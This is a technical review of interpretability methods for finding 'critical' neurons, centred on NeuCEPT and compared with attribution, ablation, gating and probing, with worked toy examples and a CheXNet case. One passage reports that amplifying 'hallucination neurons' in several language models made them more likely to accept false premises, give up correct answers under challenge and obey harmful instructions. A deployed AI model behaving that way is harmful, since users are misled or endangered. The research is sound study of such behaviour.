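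In 2016, Candès and colleagues had no theorem about how much using an estimated distribution could weaken the guarantee, so they relied on simulations. In one simulation, with 1,500 Gaussian variables and 800 examples, they made the knockoffs from increasingly inaccurate estimates of the covariances. An estimate that was off by nearly 50% gave almost the same results as the true covariances. With errors close to 100%, the method found somewhat fewer of the true variables, but the false discovery rate stayed below the intended 10%.

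The errors in that simulation came from overfitting the covariances to a small sample, which makes knockoffs more like their originals and the method more cautious. But Candès and colleagues describe how underestimating the correlation between an important variable and an unimportant one could repeatedly cause the same false selection, because the unimportant variable would share more of the important variable's signal than its knockoff would.

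They also tested the method on real genetic data, where each variable is 0, 1 or 2, using a Gaussian approximation. The false discovery rate stayed under control even when they deliberately distorted the estimated correlations. This is encouraging for other non-Gaussian data, but many activations in a ReLU layer are exactly zero, and the pattern of zeros can depend on several neurons at once. Knockoffs that match only means and covariances won't reproduce that pattern.

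Researchers could adapt the genetic test to check the method on a particular network. Candès and colleagues kept the real variables but generated an artificial outcome from 60 variants they chose, so they knew which selections were false. Researchers could likewise keep a layer's real activations, define an artificial score that depends on, say, 20 known neurons, and run the selection on it many times. At q = 0.1, at most 10% of the selections should be false on average. A clearly higher rate would show that the knockoffs are not good enough for that layer.

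## Do other methods pick out the same neurons?

*NeuCEPT* calls neurons critical if they carry information about a class's score. Other methods rank neurons by how much they contribute to the score, by what goes wrong when they are removed, by whether they alone can preserve the prediction, or by how well a probe can read a label from them. The lists that researchers have compared overlapped more than random lists would, but a neuron that ranks high by one criterion can rank last by another.

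### Contribution to the score

For comparison, Vu and colleagues used four attribution methods, which divide a network's output among its inputs or neurons. Saliency takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a neuron's activation changes. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient as the activations move from a reference value, often zero, to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the total change in activation. DeepLift and GradientSHAP also measure contributions relative to a reference, but calculate them differently.

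In the last hidden layer, the gradient for neuron j is its weight w_j in the score. With a reference of zero, the other three methods all give w_j·h_j, where h_j is the neuron's activation.

Vu and colleagues ranked neurons for a class by adding up each neuron's attributions over all images of that class. This favours neurons that are active throughout the class. Suppose one neuron's activation is always 5, another's is 0 for half the images and 1 for the rest, and both have a weight of 1. The first neuron contributes 5 on average and the second 0.5, but only the second makes the score vary, so it alone forms the Markov blanket.

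Vu and colleagues found a neuron of the second kind in Inception-v3. Neuron 322 of one layer was not among the most active neurons for the class "goldfish", but it was active in one group of goldfish images and inactive in another. They treat activation level as the simplest form of attribution, so this example doesn't show where the four methods would have ranked the neuron.

### What goes wrong without it

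Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation, usually at zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether this damage is greater for neurons that respond mainly to one class. Their selectivity index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its mean for all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds to a single class.

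Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. Its rank correlation with the damage from removing a neuron was 0.095 in a small MNIST network and −0.428 in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information. This is a reason for caution about any information-based criterion, but it doesn't directly test NeuCEPT's. They measured how much information each neuron alone carries about the class, whereas NeuCEPT looks for neurons that jointly explain the score within one class.

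Ablating one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that do the same job. Suppose two neurons are both 1 for images of a class and 0 otherwise, and the network recognises the class when their sum exceeds ½. Removing either one doesn't change the network's answers, but removing both makes it miss every image of the class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as a reason why ablating single neurons can be misleading.

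In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They treated each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer as one unit. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on other images.

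| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing just the top four units lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. Across the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping those 20 and removing all the others lowered it by only 3.6 points.

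Vu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a few neurons contribute most to a prediction, and it is good evidence for that. It doesn't contradict Morcos and colleagues, who measured damage over all classes together. The right-hand column shows that the 20 ski-resort units hardly matter on that measure. Total accuracy may also stay the same because an ablation that harms some classes can improve accuracy on others, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) suggests.

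The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a neuron's activation with its mean did more damage than replacing it with zero.

### Enough to preserve the prediction

In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues look for the channels that are enough to preserve a network's prediction for one image. They multiply each channel by a gate, a number that starts at 1, and adjust the gates over 30 steps to reduce a loss. The loss is the cross-entropy between the original and gated predictions, plus a penalty on the sum of the gates that pushes many of them to zero. The channels whose gates stay above zero form the image's critical path.

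In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, an average of 13.5% of the channels was enough to preserve the network's top prediction. Pruning by the size of weights or activations left about 89% of them. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of channels with the largest gates in each path, or 0.13% of all channels, accuracy fell by about 34 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues train only the gates and leave the network's weights unchanged. Vu and colleagues object that this method trains a second network, which may not work like the original. They are wrong about the training, but their objection is partly valid because closing a gate changes the input to every later layer and can activate neurons that were inactive before.

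For example, suppose that for some image two first-layer neurons a and e both equal 1. The next layer computes b = ReLU(a) and c = ReLU(e − a), and the output is b + c. Then b is 1, c is 0 and the output is 1. Keeping only a and b preserves this output. Keeping only e and c also preserves it, because c rises to 1 when a is removed. A search for a small sufficient set could therefore return either pair, although c contributed nothing in the original network.

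Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this happens in practice. They wrote a pruning algorithm that removes only active neurons, and ran it on VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images until a tenth of the neurons remained. About 69% of those left had been inactive before the pruning. They designed this algorithm to fail, but even with Wang and colleagues' method, about 8% of the selected neurons had been inactive.

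Khakzar and colleagues therefore prefer to select neurons by their contribution, which is zero for any inactive neuron. This makes sense for explaining a single image, but ignoring inactivity would be a mistake when dividing a class into groups. For example, one group of goldfish images can be identified by the inactivity of neuron 322.

### Readable by a probe

Another method ranks neurons by their weights in a linear probe. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) trains a probe to predict a linguistic property from the neurons of language networks, then ranks neurons with larger absolute weights higher. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) adds elastic-net regularisation, which penalises both the absolute and the squared weights. The penalty on absolute weights tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group, while the penalty on squared weights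 spreads the weight over the group.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings directly:

- Linear uses a linear probe's weights.
- Gaussian adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most improves a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations.
- Probeless uses no classifier and ranks neurons by how much their mean activation differs between labels.

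The comparison covered the top 100 of 768 neurons from each of three rankings, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. Three random lists of this length would share about 1.7 neurons on average. The three rankings shared more than that in all 156 cases, so some neurons ranked highly by every method. Linear and Probeless usually had the largest overlap, as expected, since both look for neurons that separate the labels.

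Researchers often judge a ranking by how well a probe does on the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. In some cases, one probe did better with a reversed ranking than another did with its own ranking in the original order. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate on those the Gaussian method chose than on those with the largest weights in the linear probe itself.

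Changing the activations of the neurons chosen by Probeless affected the model's predictions more than changing the neurons chosen by the two probe-based rankings, although Probeless had not done best in the probing tests. So the best neurons for reading a property are not always the ones the network uses.

### Two neurons that matter only together

A small example shows how far the criteria can diverge. Suppose a layer has two independent neurons, a and b, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. The label is their product, which is XOR in another notation, and the later layers compute it exactly.

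| Criterion | Result for a and b |
|---|---|
| Information about the label | 0 bits each, 1 bit together |
| Markov blanket | Contains both |
| Integrated Gradients, from zero | Each receives half of the output |
| Ablation | Setting either to 0 makes every output 0 |
| Enough to preserve the prediction | Only both together |
| Weights of the best linear probe | 0 for both |

No linear probe can classify more than three of the four points correctly, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives both neurons zero weight. A researcher who ranked neurons by probe weight would conclude that neither matters, although the network's answer depends only on these two.

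Both neurons are critical by NeuCEPT's definition when images of both classes are included. Its procedure could still miss them, because both would look useless if the knockoff statistic came from the Lasso, which is linear.

### Adding noise to the other neurons

Vu and colleagues tested their selection against the four attribution methods by adding noise to a layer while partly shielding the neurons each method had selected. If those neurons matter most, the network should remain accurate. The test works as follows:

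1. Draw a random number δ between 0 and 1 for each neuron in the layer.
2. Multiply δ by 2^(−γ) if the neuron is among the method's top k. With γ = 3, for example, a shielded neuron gets an eighth of the noise it would otherwise get.
3. Rescale the noise to a chosen overall level, add it to the activations and record the accuracy.

Every method gets the same random numbers, so differences in accuracy come only from the choice of neurons to shield.

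Vu and colleagues plotted accuracy against noise for two layers of a LeNet trained to tell even digits from odd ones, and two layers of a VGG trained to tell animals from objects. They conclude that the neurons selected by NeuCEPT had more predictive power than those from the other methods in most of the experiments. In some cases the methods were about equal on average but differed on individual classes, which suggests that they had selected different neurons. NeuCEPT was only comparable with the other methods when applied to LeNet's input pixels in 4 × 4 groups.

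Even a clear win would not show that the chosen neurons carry information about the scores. LeNet's choice between even and odd depends on the difference between two scores, which is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. If neuron j has weight v_j in that sum, noise of size n on the neuron changes the difference by v_j·n, whatever its activation was. The neurons most worth shielding are therefore roughly those with the largest |v_j|, though noise on different neurons can cancel out. A neuron that never varies within a class could be among them, even though it carries no information about that class's scores.

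The test therefore measures how strongly the selected neurons influence the answer, which is closer to what Saliency measures than to NeuCEPT's definition of critical. The noise also isn't adjusted to each neuron's usual range, so it can be much larger than the signal in a neuron whose activations are normally small. When Morcos and colleagues added noise to networks, they scaled it by each neuron's variance to avoid this.

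### Are single neurons the right units?

A list of critical neurons depends on the choice of axes, even though linear separability doesn't. If we rotate the axes in the two-neuron example by 45 degrees, the new neurons are u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

| (a, b) | Label | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −√2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −√2 |

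The best linear probe still gets three of the four points right, because a rotation is an injective affine map. But u alone now determines the label, which is 1 whenever u is not zero, and so does v alone. The only sufficient set before the rotation was {a, b}, whereas {u} and {v} are now each sufficient. The next layer's weights could undo the rotation, so the network's outputs need not change.

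The main reason to think a network's own axes are special is that the activation function works on each neuron separately, so rotating the sums before ReLU would generally change the result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) tested whether the axes matter in trained networks by ablating random directions as well as units. The units were more specialised towards particular classes than the random directions, but the two kinds of ablation differed little in their effect on accuracy over all classes.

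Some single units also respond to recognisable things. In Bau and colleagues' scene network, unit 150 responds to airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the training labels. A threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

On the other hand, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. These networks did not need class-selective neurons, and learning them sometimes made the networks worse. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* finds that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the data.

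Researchers can also study units other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any single number computed from the input as a unit, including a weighted combination of neurons or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to split a layer's activations into interpretable parts). A simple check of NeuCEPT could rotate the layer's activations at random and repeat the selection. If equally short lists of rotated axes predicted the score just as well, the original neurons would have no special status.

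### Small sets of neurons in language models

Language models have far more neurons than LeNet, so researchers often use sparse probes, which give most neurons a weight of zero, to look for small sets of neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to find neurons that seemed to respond to a single feature of the text, but warned that it was hard to prove a neuron responded to only that feature.

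Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output at the words containing the answer. They then fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, to tell false answers from true ones, and selected the neurons with positive weights. This method combines two of the criteria above, contribution and readability.

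The selected neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. The table compares the accuracy of probes on these neurons with that of probes on the same number of random neurons (random → selected, in per cent).

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 61.7 → 78.4 | 59.4 → 75.5 | 80.9 → 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1 → 81.0 | 52.8 → 69.5 | 57.4 → 86.6 |
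| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 → 76.9 | 56.0 → 71.0 | 56.9 → 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 → 83.6 | 61.8 → 72.0 | 58.2 → 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 → 70.1 | 52.9 → 66.0 | 50.6 → 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 → 82.7 | 66.9 → 74.3 | 69.6 → 96.7 |

The selected neurons outperformed random neurons in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where they did worse than chance. However, random neurons are a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much better a probe on all the neurons would do.

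Gao and colleagues also multiplied the selected activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The increase wasn't always steady. For example, as the factor rose, Gemma-3-4B gave in to challenges more often at first, then less. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, so "hallucination neurons" may be too narrow a name.

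Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Their probes used only two to nine neurons each and again detected false answers, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.97. They say their results exceed the original ones on two of three datasets, but they compare AUCs with differences in accuracy, which are on different scales.

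Switching the neurons off had a small effect. On trivia, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered it, to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with the choice of neurons. One possible reason that accuracy fell rather than rose with the "hallucination neurons" off is that refusals counted as wrong answers, so a less compliant model would score lower.

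Cavus and colleagues then checked whether the search on Gemma would return the same neurons again:

- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron that was not selected.
- When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the lists had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either list) of 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. Two lists of eight that share five neurons score 0.45.
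- When they penalised squared weights instead of absolute ones, at most a quarter of the selected neurons appeared in an equally long list of the largest weights.

Different question sets also produced different neurons. The lists from general web questions and biomedical questions shared no neurons, yet the probe trained on the web questions detected false biomedical answers with an AUC of 0.809. Different sets of correlated neurons can evidently carry the same information. Two methods that return different neurons may therefore still have found the same distinction in the layer, and comparing how the two sets group the inputs is a better test of agreement than comparing the lists.

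## What do critical neurons reveal that a probe on the task's labels does not?

A probe trained on the labels "even" and "odd" measures how well a layer separates even digits from odd ones, but not whether it also separates the 2s from the 4s. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu and colleagues used critical neurons to look for groups of digits within each class. The main example is two networks whose even/odd probes scored almost the same but whose critical neurons grouped the digits differently.

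### Two networks with the same even/odd scores

Vu and colleagues compared two LeNets trained to tell whether an MNIST digit is even or odd. Network A started from the weights of a network already trained to recognise all ten digits, while network B started from random weights. They first fitted linear probes for even and odd, and found little difference between the two networks at any layer. They then grouped the images by the activations of the critical neurons, and in A these groups corresponded to digits. Finally, they fitted probes for all ten digits, which did clearly better on A than on B.

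The tie on even and odd digits is not surprising, since both readouts depend on the two classes being nearly separable in the last hidden layer. High accuracy on this task also limits how much one network can outperform another. Tartaglione and Grangetto (2020), in *A non-discriminatory approach to ethical deep learning*, trained a different version of LeNet on even and odd digits and classified 99.32% of the test images correctly, which leaves at most 0.68 points to gain.

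The earlier layers don't have to tie, but the task may be too easy for much of a difference to develop. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) compares a network with one hidden layer to various linear models at deciding whether the digits in a strip of MNIST images add up to an even number. With one image, the network did only slightly better than the linear models. With three, it reached almost 80% accuracy, while the linear models barely beat chance. The parity of a single digit is therefore a poor test for distinguishing two sets of hidden layers.

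The gap on ten digits may have arisen because digit training improved A's layers, or because even/odd training damaged separability that B had from the start. The second explanation is plausible because Alain and Bengio's ten-digit probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* reached an error of 2% on an untrained MNIST network. Probing a LeNet with B's initial weights would help to distinguish the two explanations.

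### Planting groups for the method to find

Vu and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean how a network reaches a prediction, and they model it as a hidden variable C with a few possible values. For example, C might be 0 for one group of goldfish images and 1 for another, with different activation patterns in each group. They require the critical neurons to determine C, or at least to reduce the uncertainty about it considerably, and call this property explainability power.

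In an ordinary network, nobody knows the value of C for any image, so there is nothing to check the method against. Vu and colleagues therefore create known groups through what they call prior-knowledge training. They train a network on fine labels, such as the ten digits, and then continue training it on coarser task labels, such as even and odd. They expect the network to keep using what it learned about the digits, so that it recognises an even digit by recognising a 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. A good method should then recover these five groups from images that the network labels "even".

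If the method doesn't recover the digit groups, it's hard to tell whether the selection missed the right neurons, the clustering failed, or the second round of training erased the groups. A successful recovery is also hard to interpret. Images of the same digit look alike, so clusters based on almost any neurons, or even on the pixels, will match the digits to some extent. Comparing the result with Network B helps, because that network receives the same images but had no digit training.

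This control is imperfect because A has had more training in total. A third network could start from weights trained for just as long on labels unrelated to the digits. If its layers resembled B's, the extra training alone couldn't explain the difference between A and B.

### From critical neurons to clusters

The method takes the images of one class, records the activations of the selected neurons for each image, and groups images with similar activations. This clustering doesn't use the digit labels. To find out what the images in a cluster have in common, someone has to look at them or compare the clusters with known labels.

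Clustering can depend heavily on which neurons are used. Suppose a class contains only 2s and 4s, and a layer has two neurons. The first has an activation of 0 for every 2 and 0.2 for every 4. The second measures the slant of the handwriting, and its activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10 for both digits. K-means, a common clustering method, places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres. With two centres, it splits these images at a slant of 5, and each cluster contains as many 2s as 4s. If it uses only the first neuron, its two clusters match the digits perfectly.

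A linear probe trained to tell 2s from 4s avoids this problem because it can give the slant a weight of 0. The clustering method has no labels to show that the slant is irrelevant, so someone has to choose the neurons first. Choosing them by their information about the class's score helps only if the slant doesn't affect that score. If it does, the slant neuron is critical too, and including it may still keep the method from separating the digits.

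In this example the digits are linearly separable even though the clusters on the whole layer don't reveal them. The opposite can't happen with k-means. A point x is closest to the centre m for which |x − m|² is smallest, and

−½|x − m|² = m·x − ½|m|² − ½|x|².

The |x|² term in the squared distance from x to a centre m is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest linear score m·x − ½|m|². If k-means clusters on ten neurons match the five even digits exactly, a linear probe can therefore separate those digits on the same ten neurons, and also on the whole layer. This makes a ten-digit probe fitted after a good clustering only partly independent evidence. Using the same images to suggest a label and to test it is a separate problem, because it is circular.

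### Measuring how well the clusters match the digits

Vu and colleagues score a clustering by the clusters' entropy, which is the uncertainty about the fine label that remains once we know an image's cluster. If cluster k contains n_k of the n images, and a share p_kd of them shows digit d, then

H = Σ_k (n_k/n)·H_k, where H_k = −Σ_d p_kd·log₂ p_kd.

Lower values are better. For a class of five equally common digits, a single cluster contributes the following:

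| Contents of the cluster | Entropy H_k |
|---|---|
| 20% of each digit | 2.32 bits |
| Half one digit, half another | 1.00 bit |
| 90% one digit, 2.5% of each of the other four | 0.67 bits |
| 90% one digit, 10% of one other | 0.47 bits |
| One digit only | 0 bits |

A cluster that is 90% pure can still have more than a quarter of the maximum entropy, and two equally pure clusters can differ in entropy if their errors are spread differently across the labels.

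Vu and colleagues ran the experiment on LeNet, with even and odd digits, and on VGG, with the six kinds of animal and four kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. If the kinds are equally common, the entropy without any information is 2.58 bits for the animals and 2 bits for the objects. An entropy of 1 bit is a better result for animals than for objects, so we should compare methods only within the same class.

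They report that NeuCEPT consistently detected the planted groups in both networks. They also compared its neurons with those chosen by attribution methods, and argue that a neuron with high attribution doesn't necessarily help identify mechanisms. One reason is that the attribution rankings they used favour neurons that are active throughout a class. If a neuron's activation never varies within the class, clustering on it can't reveal subclasses. Attribution needn't always do worse, though, because a neuron that is strongly active for one digit and inactive for the others can rank high in both NeuCEPT's ranking and an attribution ranking.

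In the LeNet experiments, the entropy was lowest at five clusters, which is the number of digits in each class. Using more clusters can raise the entropy because a clustering method usually computes all its clusters anew for each number of clusters, and the new ones may cut across the digits. If the method only split existing clusters, the entropy could never rise, and it would reach 0 once every image had its own cluster.

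For example, suppose that three examples of the digit 2 lie at 0, 0 and 3 on a line, and three of the digit 4 lie at 4, 7 and 7. With two centres, k-means separates the digits and H is 0. With three, it groups the points as {0, 0}, {3, 4} and {7, 7}, which raises H to ⅓ of a bit. If the critical neurons do divide each class into five compact groups, one would hope to see a minimum at five.

However, researchers can't use the clusters' entropy to choose the number of clusters in an ordinary network, because calculating it requires the fine labels. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses the silhouette score, which doesn't need labels, when sorting the image patches that most strongly activate a neuron. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster.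 In the example above, the average score is 0.50 with two clusters and 0.89 with three, so a researcher using it would choose three groups, although there are only two digits. A method that recovers planted groups when given their number could therefore still miscount groups when the number is unknown.

### Is A more linearly separable than B?

Vu and colleagues conclude that A is "more linearly separable" than B, and that a linear probe may fail to show this. Their conclusion is right when the labels are the ten digits, but unsupported when the labels are even and odd. Separability depends on the labels as well as the points, so the two kinds of probe tested different properties of the same layers.

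The even/odd probes therefore measured what they were supposed to, and correctly showed that the two networks were about equally good at separating even from odd. The critical neurons added a reason to try different labels. A researcher could have thought of those labels without the neurons, since every MNIST image comes with its digit, and one who knew how A had been trained would probably have tried a ten-digit probe first.

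As the first section noted, neither kind of separability guarantees the other. Suppose a layer of one neuron places the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. If digit c gets the score c·x − c²/2, the right digit always scores highest:

| Position x | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | **2** | 1.5 | 0 |
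| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | **8** |

A probe for the four digits is perfectly accurate here, but a probe for even and odd can draw only one boundary, so it classifies at most three of the four positions correctly.

Suppose a layer sends every even digit to one point and every odd digit to another. An even/odd probe is then 100% accurate. A ten-digit probe can predict only one digit at each point, so its accuracy is at most 20% if the digits are equally common. An even/odd probe can therefore score 100% while a ten-digit probe scores anywhere from 20% to 100%.

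One connection, however, helps to interpret the gap between A and B. If a layer separates even from odd, and also separates the digits within each of those classes, then it separates all ten digits. To see why, let u be a linear score that is at least m for every even image and at most −m for every odd one, with m greater than 0. Let each digit also have a linear score, such that the correct digit scores highest among the five in its class. Adding T·u to the scores of the five even digits and subtracting it from those of the five odd digits doesn't change the order within either class. For an even image, with T positive, this raises every even digit's score by at least 2Tm relative to every odd digit's. For an odd image, it raises the odd digits' scores relative to the even ones by at least the same amount. If T is large enough, the correct digit therefore scores highest among all ten.

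Therefore, if a layer separates even digits from odd ones but fails to separate all ten digits, it must be failing to separate digits within the even or odd class. Real layers separate the two classes only approximately, but A and B did so about equally well, so the gap between them on the ten digits presumably reflects how they arranged the digits within each class. The clusters on critical neurons also differed within the classes.

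### When every grouping is separable

In one arrangement, separating the fine labels does guarantee separability for the coarse ones. Suppose that each digit's images all lie at a single point, and that the ten points are affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the flat surface through the others, as with the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron. Some hyperplane then separates the points however we divide them into two groups, as with a few thousand images in a very wide layer. Ten such points need at least nine dimensions, and LeNet's last hidden layer has 84.

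At the other extreme, the digits lie in order along a line. The best accuracies in this table apply when the digits are equally common.

| Arrangement of the digits 0 to 9 | Ten-digit probe | Separable ways to split them five against five | Best even/odd accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order along a line | Perfect | 1 of 126 | 60% |
| In order around a circle | Perfect | 5 of 126 | 60% |
| Ten affinely independent points | Perfect | 126 of 126 | 100% |

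On the circle, a straight line can separate each digit from the other nine, so the digits are strongly separable. But for most ways of splitting the digits into two groups, no straight line separates the groups.

After long training, networks can approach neural collapse, in which the class means are equally far from each other. This is close to the third arrangement, so a network trained to recognise ten digits may be able to tell even from odd by changing only its readout. That would make A a natural starting point for even/odd training, which would hardly need to rearrange the digits.

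Images scatter around their means, though, and the same amount of scatter causes more errors in some groupings than in others. If the ten means are all 1 apart, an image less than 0.5 from its own digit's mean is always nearest to that mean. The average of the five even means is only about 0.45 from the average of the five odd ones, and the best even/odd boundary runs halfway between these averages, about 0.22 from every mean. An image 0.3 from its mean can therefore be on the wrong side of this boundary and still be classified as the right digit.

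*Poisson Variational Autoencoder* describes shattering dimensionality, a single measure that covers all the groupings. It fits a linear classifier to each way of dividing the ten MNIST digits into two groups of five, then averages the classifiers' accuracy on held-out images. The paper counts 252 ways, twice the number in the table, because it treats even against odd and odd against even as separate tasks. It uses the measure to compare variational autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress images and reconstruct them.

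The same measure would make the comparison between A and B more precise. If digit training made the digits nearly affinely independent in A, all 126 groupings should be easy to separate there. In B, the even/odd grouping should be easier to separate than the others. A ten-digit probe can't establish this by itself, since it also scores perfectly on the line.

### Digit groups in a network without digit training

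Tartaglione and Grangetto provide independent evidence about a network like B. They trained a LeNet only to tell even digits from odd ones, kept the directions that contain 95% of the variation in one of its later layers, and ran k-means with ten centres. Four of the centres matched the average activations of the digits 0, 4, 5 and 9. In the first convolutional layer, some centres were close to the averages for 0, 1 and 7. Some digit groups can therefore appear without any planting, so A and B probably differ only in degree.

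Tartaglione and Grangetto wanted to remove such groups. Their aim was to stop networks from using attributes such as ethnicity, and the digits served as a test case. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows when two images of the same digit have similar activations. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, so the penalty pushes images of the same digit towards right angles. In the later layer, it had the following effect:

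| Weight of the penalty in the loss | Similarity term after training | Even/odd errors per 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 85 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 677 |

At a weight of 0.1, the similarity term had fallen by more than 80%, but the network made only 17 more errors per 10,000 images. Like the comparison of A and B, this shows that the arrangement inside a class can change a lot while performance on the task's labels barely changes.

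At the strongest setting, no k-means centre was close to the average of any digit. Tartaglione and Grangetto also calculated how often neurons were in the same state, on or off, for two images. With the penalty, their states matched more often for two images of the same parity than for an even and an odd one, but within each parity they matched about as often for different digits as for the same digit. The layer had come close to the example in which all even digits lie at one point. A linear probe might still have distinguished the digits, since k-means can fail on classes that a hyperplane separates perfectly.

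### Later tests, and groups without known labels

The comparison between A and B comes from one research group, both networks are very small, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The VGG experiment extends the clustering result to a larger network, but it also uses planted groups.

Cao and colleagues, including NeuCEPT co-author Thai, later masked the neurons that NeuCEPT selected for two ImageNet classes and found that the network's predictions stayed the same. This seems to conflict with *NeuCEPT*'s own noise test, in which the selected neurons generally mattered more than those from the attribution methods. Two classes are too few to settle the question, and other neurons may have compensated for the masked ones.

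The result is also compatible with the clustering, because a neuron that distinguishes two kinds of goldfish image can reveal a group inside the class even if the network would recognise a goldfish without it. But then different activations alone don't show that the groups are different mechanisms. Vu and colleagues define a mechanism as something that determines how the prediction is generated. Showing that the groups differ in this way would require changing the activations that distinguish them and observing a different effect in each group.

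Cao and colleagues define important neurons by intervention. For a given neuron, they collect the image patches that activate it most, then look for the set of neurons in the previous layer whose removal changes this collection most. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they instead rank the earlier neurons by integrated gradients, and they report a strong correlation between this ranking and the effect of removal. Their method explains what a neuron responds to, whereas NeuCEPT's explains differences in a class's score, so the two may select different neurons.

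Clustering on critical neurons is most useful when nobody has a list of finer labels to probe for. Vu and colleagues applied it to CheXNet, a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Of the 2,978 images that the network had labelled as pneumonia, 60.6% really showed it, but in one cluster of 150 images, only 36.7% did. In a random group of 150, the share would fall within about 8 points of 60.6% in 19 cases out of 20, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the cluster consists mostly of repeated X-rays of a few patients.

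Vu and colleagues examined which parts of the images had influenced the network and found that it had generally based the false alarms on features outside the lungs. A probe trained on the label "pneumonia" would have given one score for all these images together, and no existing label marked the 150 as a group. Doctors could use this finding to decide which of the network's warnings to check first, if its warnings are equally unreliable for new X-rays assigned to the same group.

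## Do other networks keep subclasses they were never trained to tell apart?

Many networks keep these subclasses separate if the subclasses look different enough and training doesn't actively pull them together. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know the subclass labels but withhold them from the network. Such labels usually don't exist for pretrained networks like Inception-v3 and CheXNet, so it is harder to tell what a group of images has in common and whether the network treats that group differently.

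### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unlikely pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training images. They then tried to recover the ten original classes from its last hidden layer:

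1. For each merged class, they reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
2. They used k-means to divide the images of each merged class into two clusters, which gave ten clusters in all.
3. They trained a linear probe on the original layer to predict an image's cluster.
4. They matched the clusters to the ten classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy on new images.

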